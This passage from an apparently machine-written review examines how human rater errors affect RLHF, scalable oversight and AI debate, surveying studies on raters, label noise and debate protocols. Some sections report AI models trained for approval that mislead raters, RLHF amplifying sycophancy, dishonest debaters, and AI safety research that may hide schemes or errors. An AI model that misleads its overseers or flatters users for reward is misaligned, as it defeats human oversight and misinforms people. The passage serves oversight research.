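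The three researchers reran the version with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as rewards rose, so the original result may have depended partly on the older model. They found milder problems in the programming version, including a length limit that may have encouraged dense code, but did not rerun the training.

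This is good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models less readily than Wen and colleagues suggested. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They did not repeat the tests on people. For HRA, the most important result is that raters working under the same conditions made many more errors with the misleading outputs, whatever made those outputs misleading.

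### Questioning a model or deferring to it

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts. In 399 attempts at exam-style factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Those who sent none did best. The team suggests that much of the benefit came from a simple rule of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

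This rule can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never evaluates the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 48%, and the model gets 65% right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65, or about 76%. If the model improves to 95%, the rule gives 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points and still misses every mistake the model makes on questions they don't know the answer to.

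The transcripts aren't proof that people followed this rule. People probably send more messages on harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning helped. For questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary study with 192 people and questions too specialized for most of them to answer unaided. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so they must have rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Another group first read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the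 model got wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research

The main study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each of two answers, saw the answer of a 2023 OpenAI model, and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave their final probabilities. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

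Half of the participants also received a research guide in which the same model suggested questions to look into. Their final answers were 73% correct, compared with 74% for those without a guide (p = 0.19). The model had answered 75% correctly. At 20 minutes a question, the group did roughly 1,700 hours of research and was no more accurate than if everyone had agreed with the model.

Research also made participants more confident in the model's wrong answers. Gaining confidence in a particular wrong answer can be reasonable, but people who weigh what they find correctly should lose confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching reveals a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become 83% confident, even though some of those answers are wrong. Someone who does find one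 should drop to 27%. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 60%.

Only 12 answers were wrong, and they may have been unusually hard to disprove. Participants also moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research helped them somewhat. But many took a lack of contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

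Flaws in the research guides partly explain why they failed. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. Recchia and colleagues also suspect that the guides added mental effort, so participants followed them mechanically. An HRA analyst would usually count written guidance as an improvement, but the model that had made the mistake also wrote these guides.

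### Are these biases conditions or failure modes?

Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes.

They call confirmation bias a "possible failure mode" of oversight, but in HRA a failure mode is the mental step that fails. A rater who trusts the model may never look for a contradiction, which is a failure of detection, and another may find one but explain it away, which is a failure of understanding. Either bias could cause either failure, so HRA would treat both biases as factors, roughly as IDHEAS-ECA does when it assigns a value of 0.026 to a bias toward the wrong strategy.

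The NRC's tables treat such a bias as a fixed feature of the situation, but other conditions may strengthen it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that mental workload makes automation bias worse. A tired rater might therefore make more ordinary errors and also defer more to the model. An analyst who entered fatigue and bias separately and added their effects would miss that interaction.

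### When an AI assistant helps a rater

An assistant that improves raters' average accuracy can still make them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described this as over-trust. Raters can also ignore an assistant that is right.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested how much the form of help matters. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The assistant was an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

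The team tested ten versions of the task with separate groups of raters, including one version with no assistance. These are the results for three of them on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the assistant's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
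| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 43% |

The team calculated the last figure from its statistical model, in which a wrong verdict with reasoning multiplied the odds of error by about 2.2. The version with only quotations gave raters material to reason from and left the conclusion to them. It was the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy.

The 43% also allows a rough check on HRA. Unassisted raters made errors on 38.5% of the sentences that the assistant misjudged. Combining that with IDHEAS-ECA's value of 0.3 for misleading information gives 1 − (0.615 × 0.7), or 57%, which matches the measured error rate. Using the value of 0.026 for bias instead gives only 40%. The match may well be luck, since nobody chose the entry in advance. An analyst could apply the 0.3 only to sentences that the assistant misjudged, and a developer who already knew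 which those were would not need raters.

Verdicts raised average accuracy slightly, but not significantly, in this test. However, they also push everyone toward the same wrong answers. A developer who looked only at the average might prefer verdicts to no assistance and end up with more systematic error.

Jain and colleagues also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. With the bonus, unassisted raters were more accurate on the sentences the assistant had misjudged (67.1%, up from 61.4%). But raters who saw the assistant's verdicts still followed the wrong ones, although they had all been warned that the assistant could be mistaken.

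Practice seems to have helped more. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, so the odds of error fell by a factor of about 1.6. HEART's maximum multiplier for inexperience is 3, so the change is within the range HRA would predict. Some of the improvement may reflect which raters returned. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The best form of help therefore depends on the raters' skill.

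In the most accurate arrangement, the AI rated the sentences it was confident about, and groups of people with quotations voted on the rest. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This works only if the AI's confidence reliably predicts its accuracy.

### Can debate make up for missing knowledge?

When two AI models argue for opposite answers, the judge may not need to know the subject if each debater exposes the other's mistakes. Some formal versions of debate are designed to tolerate a limited amount of judge error.

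Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single model argued for one assigned answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

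The improvement is real but modest. Judges started below 50% because the researchers had given about half of them a false belief about the topic. If the debate had only made all the judges doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The percentages suggest a group of about 92 judges. If so, the data are also compatible with a true accuracy of 50% after the debate. Weighted voting by several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

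Debate may work better when judges know something about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease with 70.1% accuracy after debate. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, however, raters who saw two opposing reports scored 64.9%, slightly below raters who had no help. They did not over-trust the assistant. They may have ignored it because the two reports together were twice as long as any other form of help. The assistant's designers had not trained it to argue both sides.

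Carro and colleagues note that debate did well in earlier experiments mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The debaters can then settle a dispute by quoting the text. A gap in skill is harder to overcome, because a judge who has never studied contract law, for example, may read the decisive clause without recognizing that it is decisive.

None of these experiments varied how much time judges had, so they can't show whether more time would help. There is some evidence about difficulty, but it comes from games between AI models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four such games. Oversight failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger, though debate held up best of the four.

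In *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of solutions with errors marked by experts, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy might fall on harder questions because judges become more confused, or because debaters win more often with false arguments, which would teach the debaters to be dishonest. Most experiments record only the verdict, so they don't show which cause is responsible, or whether a judge who rejected a flawed answer had found the real flaw. Asking judges to identify the error would provide that information.

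### When the raters are experts

Hiring experts narrows the knowledge gap, but experts may still disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals for safety research, with four researchers on each set. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, which is barely above chance. Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart out of five. They estimate that another expert would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time.

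The 77% describes agreement on cases chosen for being clear, so it is weak evidence of experts' accuracy across all proposals. Discussion did not reliably increase agreement with researchers outside it. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgments made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% among all judgments, which could be chance. Confidence ratings collected after discussion may therefore help more in choosing which labels to keep than discussion helps in improving all of them.

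The full *TASTE* paper also classifies the reasons for disagreement, using an AI model to sort transcripts of the discussions. The right-hand column below gives an HRA interpretation of its categories.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | Would better working conditions help? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, with more time or a clearer layout |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Yes, with clearer text |
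| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Perhaps, with clearer instructions |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Only if they had time to look for it |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% | Probably not |
| Different views of what makes a proposal valuable | 21% | No, and neither may be wrong |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

HRA's usual remedies would apply most directly to the first three rows, which make up 28% of the disagreements. That is a substantial share for highly trained people who had about six minutes per proposal. But most of the identified reasons concern what the researchers knew, expected or valued.

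### Would better conditions still help?

There is a good case that raters would make fewer errors under better conditions. Practice improved fact-checking, and so did showing people quotations without a verdict. People could do the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, since others without a time limit had supplied the answer key. The raters had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so the misleading arguments may have worked largely because nobody had time to check them. We can't tell from the study, because all the raters had the same time limit.

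The main evidence that knowledge matters more than time is that Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had far more time and still did no better than the model. In the fact-checking study, money did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Extra time also helps less if the rater doesn't know what to look for. A lawyer may be able to check a point of evidence law in twenty minutes, but someone who has to learn the subject first may need far longer.

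Both cases can be right because they apply to different items. Suppose some items are too hard for a rater under any realistic conditions, and the rater guesses on those. On the rest, the rater errs 10% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones.

| Share of items beyond the rater | Errors in good conditions | Errors in bad conditions | Odds multiplier for bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
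| 0% | 10% | 20% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 14% | 23% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 34% | 38% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 46% | 47% | 1.04 |

Bad conditions double the error rate on every item the rater can judge, but in the last row their overall effect almost disappears. A small measured effect on difficult material is therefore weak evidence that conditions don't matter, because raters may have been unable to judge most of the material under any conditions. The small multipliers measured for time limits and interfaces in ordinary labeling could partly have the same cause.

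Assuming that raters guess on items they can't judge is also optimistic. If a model has learned to make wrong answers attractive, raters might choose wrongly on 70% of those items. If they can't judge 60% of all items, the error rate would then be 46% even in good conditions, and most of the errors would be in the same direction.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both the time limit and the source of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' reading task would suit it because the questions have known answers. Some raters would get three minutes and others half an hour, and each group would see arguments the model wrote before and after the approval training. If the training raised error rates only among the hurried raters, longer deadlines would be a defense. If it raised them equally in both groups, the developer would need to change what raters see or use different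 raters.

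## What mathematics and simulation say about the effect of rater error on a model

Raters will make some errors under any working conditions, so developers need to know how much those errors harm the model. The harm depends on the errors' causes as well as their frequency.

### Errors in both directions and errors in one

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and then accidentally records the opposite choice with probability ε. The data show a choice of A when the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or preferred B and slipped:

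p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If the true preference for A, p, is 0.9 and the flip rate, ε, is 0.2, the recorded preference for A is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' rewards shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. The order stays the same at any flip rate below one half, which is the condition that *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) places on its noise rate.

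Random flips still do harm. With ε at 0.2, a developer needs nearly three times as many comparisons to tell which of two closely matched answers people prefer. Flips also shrink large reward gaps the most. If 99.9% of raters would reject a dangerous answer, its gap falls from 6.9 to 1.38, not far above the 1.05 that remains, after the same flips, for an answer that 90% would reject. The comparisons then give the reward model a much weaker signal that the dangerous answer is far worse.

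Suppose that 40% of attentive raters prefer the longer of two answers, and that a quarter of the time tired raters pick the longer one without reading either. The recorded preference for the longer answer is then 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.55. This reverses the majority preference, so the reward model learns that the worse answer is better.

Tiredness reversed the order with fewer wrong labels than random flips would need. It changed only 15% of all labels, because 40% of the choices made without reading would have gone to the longer answer anyway. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels would have given 0.45 and preserved the order.

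If raters choose the longer answer by default in a share s of comparisons, and otherwise choose it with probability p, the order reverses once s exceeds (½ − p)/(1 − p). This threshold is 17% when p is 0.40 and 44% when p is 0.10, so close comparisons reverse first. As with other systematic errors, hiring more raters makes the wrong result more certain. In the example, a majority of 101 raters would favor the longer answer about 84% of the time.

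In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), people preferred the longer output 62% of the time and outputs with lists 69% of the time. Some of the preferred outputs were surely better, so these figures don't measure error. Simulated raters built from AI models had similar tendencies (64% for longer outputs and 63% for lists), so replacing people with AI would not necessarily remove a bias toward length.

### How training can magnify a small bias

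Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a more general formula for errors caused by a rater's condition:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the ordinary preference, f is the share of ratings made in the altered condition, and δ is how far that condition shifts the preference. In the tired-rater example, f is 0.25 and δ is 0.60, which gives the same shift of 0.15.

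Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on distress. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If so, the preference should grow with exposure to disturbing material and appear mostly in conversations about crisis or loss. This is a hypothesis, and their numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference comparisons.

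Their formula also separates bias from correlation between raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it raises the standard error of an even split from about 1.6 percentage points to 7, so a shift of 3 points would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

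A shift that small can still matter after training. Moving a preference from 0.50 to 0.53 changes the reward gap between two answers by only 0.12, but the language model is then trained to increase its reward, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its original behavior. In the ideal case, changing the reward gap by Δr multiplies the odds of producing one answer instead of the other by e^(Δr/λ). If λ is 0.1, a change of 0.12 multiplies those odds by 3.3.

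In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this condition holds when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive.

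Because the condition concerns log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with each of ten corrections. 60% prefer the agreeing answer to each of the first nine, but 99% prefer the tenth correction, which is excellent. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are −0.09, so corrections score higher on average. Flipping 10% of the labels at random keeps the order of every pair but shrinks the one large gap so much that the average becomes +0.08. Light training would now favor agreement, even though the flips favored neither side. Random error is therefore more harmful than the calculation for a single pair suggests. Heavy training might still favor the excellent correction, because it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

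Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers for those questions and fell for the others.

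This is good evidence that a biased reward model produces biased answers, but weaker evidence that raters caused the bias, because the experiment started with finished reward models. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. A developer could test this by having other people rate the same answers. SPAR-H would treat the two arrangements as identical.

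### Training language models on corrupted labels

Experiments on language models mostly support the calculation for random flips. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preferences as correct and trained a smaller model on corrupted versions of them. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat the answers it gave before this training.

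Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters and the type does not, but none of the three types they tested favors a particular kind of answer. The first flips choices at random, the second makes errors more likely when two answers are close in quality, and the third adds random error to the estimated quality of each answer. The third type draws the error for both answers from the same bell curve, so any constant bias cancels out when they are compared. A simulation of the tired raters would need errors that favor longer answers.

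The curve suggests that reducing random error from 20% to 10% would improve a model modestly, while reducing it from 45% to 35% could help a great deal. Error rates in real datasets may fall anywhere in this range. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences conflicted with the reference judgments. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset are noisy, though some of these may be legitimate disagreements. The same paper argues that noise in preference data is concentrated on ambiguous or complex prompts, so a single flip rate would describe it poorly.

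*Systematic* noise can also be harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded ratings hardly changed when the ratings shifted systematically along the scale. A rater who calls every slight preference a strong one still chooses the same answers. Random labels did more damage. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 80% with a quarter of the labels random to 72% with three quarters random and 53%, close to chance, with all of them random. Accuracy fell less on safety than on reasoning or difficult conversations.

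### Can a developer correct the labels afterwards?

If the flip rate is known, a developer can reverse its average effect:

p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With p′ at 0.74 and ε at 0.2, this correction recovers the original 0.9. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds a similar correction into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The corrected version performed better than ordinary DPO when comparisons were randomly flipped.

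An HRA estimate of ε would probably be too rough for this purpose. If the true rate is 20% and the analyst estimates 10%, the formula gives 0.80 instead of 0.90. If the analyst estimates 30%, it gives 1.1, which is impossible. Researchers testing HRA have counted estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate as precise, and both of these estimates are much closer than that.

The correction can also make a one-sided error worse. In the example of the tired raters, suppose the developer knows that 15% of the labels are wrong and treats the errors as random flips. The formula then adjusts the preference for the longer answer from the recorded 0.55 to 0.57, further from the true value of 0.40.

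Other methods look for suspicious labels without needing to know the overall error rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several of them in simulations with random flips and with flips whose probability depends on features of the pair. Its own method had the lowest relative error in both cases, though only about 0.03 lower than Chowdhury and colleagues' correction. One setting for repairing labels reversed between 27% and 85% of the flips. It worked best on the most clear-cut pairs, so slips on obvious pairs may be fairly easy to repair. A mistake that most raters share would be much harder to find, because the wrong label would match the others. The simulations tuned every method on clean data, so a developer would still need some trustworthy labels.

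Noise still harms models trained with such methods. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%. The paper's more robust version started higher but dropped almost as much, from 66.2% to 58.8%.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a one-sided error more directly. Its biased teacher scores answers by the true reward plus an extra component that shouldn't count, as if a grader gave marks for handwriting. More labels from this teacher would not average out the extra component, because the teacher rewards it consistently.

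### Simulated raters and real ones

Researchers also use simulated raters to train virtual robots. A robot's true performance is easy to score, so they can tell exactly when a label is wrong. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created several simulated raters for walking and object-handling tasks:

| Simulated rater | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
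| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its choices |
| Skipping | Declines to judge when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Records a tie when the clips are about equally good |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

Robots often learned poorly from the noisy and mistaken raters. Ties and skipped pairs did little harm, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot they worked better than the perfect rater's forced choices. This supports letting raters say they have no preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. But each simulated rater had only one fault, so we can't tell from these results what happens when a rater is both hurried and biased.

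Real raters can err much more often than the 10% in *B-Pref*. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of cases on two datasets for a simulated robot hand with a pen. Random guessing would contradict it about 50% of the time. If the excess over 50% is not due to chance, people were probably judging the clips by some other standard, as in the driving game where many raters judged the quality of decisions instead of counting points.

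Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared people with a perfect simulated rater. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a virtual figure learning to stand, walk or run. After the first round, the figures trained on human majority votes did better on all three tasks than those trained on the simulated labels, although the votes matched the simulated labels on only 58% to 75% of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could record ties.

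The advantage later reversed. After the last round of feedback, figures trained on human labels scored 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 for standing, walking and running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for those trained on simulated labels. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained on the true reward. The figure that people taught to walk ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. Agreement between raters had risen from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, so a developer who watched only agreement would have thought the labels were improving.

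The team also tested whether to train only on pairs with high agreement. After the first round, they chose 100 of the usable pairs in three ways:

| Task | Pairs with least agreement | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Walk | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Run | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

The low-agreement pairs were the worst choice, as expected. The high-agreement pairs beat a random selection only for running, and that difference was within the normal variation between training runs. One possible reason is that people agree most on obvious pairs, from which the reward model learns little about finer distinctions. Filtering by agreement may therefore remove useful comparisons along with errors.

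### Assigning work to simulated tired raters

Simulations could also show whether a developer should consider fatigue when assigning items to raters. The 2025 master's thesis *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* tested this with teams of 30 simulated raters and five ordinary classification datasets. Its program chose a rater for each item based on each rater's past accuracy, mood and number of recent labels.

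The thesis had to assume how fast raters tire, so it tested accuracy losses of 2% and 4%, applied after 50 labels and again after every 20 more. The program used the same fatigue rule as the simulated raters, so it forecast their errors accurately, and the thesis describes the better results as expected.

With the 2% loss, choosing raters by mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy produced 37% more correct labels than choosing them by past accuracy alone, but the trained model's accuracy improved by only 2.5%. This gap is another sign that a model can tolerate many scattered errors.

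Most of the gain in labels probably came from not overworking the best raters. The simulation counts fatigue over two periods of 204 labels each. If the nine most accurate raters took turns, each would do about 45 labels over both periods and never reach the first threshold. A fair test of the program would compare it with this rotation. Until someone measures how fast real raters tire, the simulation can't show how much either method would help.

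### Debates that tolerate some human errors

In the formal theory behind AI debate, the debaters break a large question into small ones, and a human answers the small ones. The method can fail if the human is systematically wrong about some of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that can tolerate a limited number of such errors without anyone needing to know which answers are wrong.

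Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may choose a rule that rejects up to a fraction ε of questions, and when the debate reaches a rejected question, he can replace the human's answer with any other. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on any set of human answers small enough to all be wrong under Irving's assumption.

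Suppose Alice's case for a program's safety rests on the answer to one question about a line of code. Bob can reject that question and win. If Alice has three separate arguments, Bob has to defeat all three without exceeding the limit on rejections. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if some argument survives every permitted set of rejections.

A rule covering every possible question would be far too long to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff each time keeps the rule from changing during the debate, and testing Cliff on sample questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of the strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

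The choice of distribution is a deeper problem. A person might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally face, but if trained debaters drew 40% of their questions from that 1%, the person would be wrong on 40% of the questions in debates. The assumption that people are rarely wrong would still hold for normal questions, but it would no longer make the debate safe. A developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but still has to assume how often people answer them correctly.

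A very broad distribution makes the rule too strict instead. Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, imagines a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs, so Bob could reject the human's answer to every one of them. Alice would then lose even when those answers were correct, unless she could prove the claim without them.

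Wei Dai also asks how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants an assumption that experiments can check, but many questions people would answer in a debate have no known correct answer. Irving replies that in some cases a team with more time and expertise could provide better answers, which would give some information about ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debate stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly.

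Neither reply fully answers the objection. A larger team may share the individual's blind spots, in which case the comparison would miss the errors that matter most. Irving concedes that raising ε until debate stops working "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the developer can allow for, which may be less than people actually make.

### Could human reliability analysis supply ε?

An HRA estimate does not supply the missing number, because a human error probability (HEP) applies to a single attempt and Irving's assumption is about how failures are spread across questions.

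An HEP of 0.2 is compatible with any ε from zero to nearly 0.4, even before accounting for the imprecision of the estimate. If people have a 20% chance of error on every question, the majority answer from enough people would always be right, so ε would be zero. If everyone is always wrong on the same fifth of the questions, ε would be 0.2. If people are wrong slightly more than half the time on some questions and never on the rest, the majority could be wrong on almost 40% of all the questions.

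HRA might be more useful for locating errors. Irving's protocol is for errors whose location is unknown, and other methods could handle errors that developers can locate. IDHEAS-ECA, for example, gives high error probabilities for misleading information and conflicting goals. A developer could look for questions with these features in trained debates and check whether debaters reach them more often as training continues. HRA would only need to rank questions roughly correctly, which it does better than it estimates probabilities.

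### Measuring a judge's ability and bias separately

Signal detection theory helped explain how time limits affect relevance judgments, and it could also help describe debate judges. In a proposed experiment, judges would rate the truth of each smaller claim in a debate, state their confidence, and then choose a winner. Researchers could then calculate each judge's d′, a measure of how well the judge tells true claims from false ones.

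Two judges with the same accuracy may need different help. Suppose the first accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while the second accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones. If half the claims are true, both judges are right 70% of the time, so HRA's single error probability would be the same for both. The second judge has the higher d′ (1.28 compared with 1.05), but a dishonest debater would get half of its false claims past that judge. Training the second judge to demand more evidence could help, while the first would need help telling true claims from false ones.

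The proposal also uses meta-d′, which measures how well confidence tracks accuracy. Dividing it by d′ gives a ratio that is low when judges feel as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. A developer should give such judges' confidence little weight when combining votes. The proposal would also train a model on psychology experiments to flag claims likely to exploit a judge's biases, then hide those claims or attach a warning. It is unknown whether a model could do this reliably in a long debate.

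The experiment would need claims already known to be true or false, the same difficulty Wei Dai raised about choosing ε. A judge's d′ could also fall as debaters learn which false claims are persuasive, so researchers would have to keep measuring it during training.

### When errors in safety research overlap

In a comment on the proposal, Irving warns that systematic bias could make the process unsafe even if humans answered every small question instead of only those the debaters selected. Improving the debate might not fix that. Irving is particularly worried about plans to use scalable oversight on AI-written safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

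*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) develops this concern. It considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to decide whether the next AI model is safe, and argues that this research could be convincing but wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

Part of the argument is that, like the programs in Wen and colleagues' study, individual papers written to win approval may contain mainly the errors that reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes unlike those reviewers are used to, and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. HRA could help estimate the effect of hurrying.

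The other part concerns how to combine papers that may each be sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is not scheming, meaning it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers share an assumption, they may all be wrong together.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption could matter. Suppose a model has a 50% prior probability of scheming, and each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption, which would raise the chance of a reassuring result for a scheming model to 80% in each paper. After ten reassuring results, the probability of scheming is then about 9%, and ten more from papers with the same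 assumption would barely change it.

Bowkis and colleagues say existing debate methods don't handle this well, because they usually combine answers to smaller questions as steps in a logical argument. A safety assessment, however, has to combine uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason. A reviewer could judge all ten papers correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by counting them as ten separate reasons for confidence.

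Their case is mainly conceptual, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. They suggest testing it by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. They also recommend experiments on problems that only experts can judge, so that researchers can count the errors nonexpert reviewers miss.
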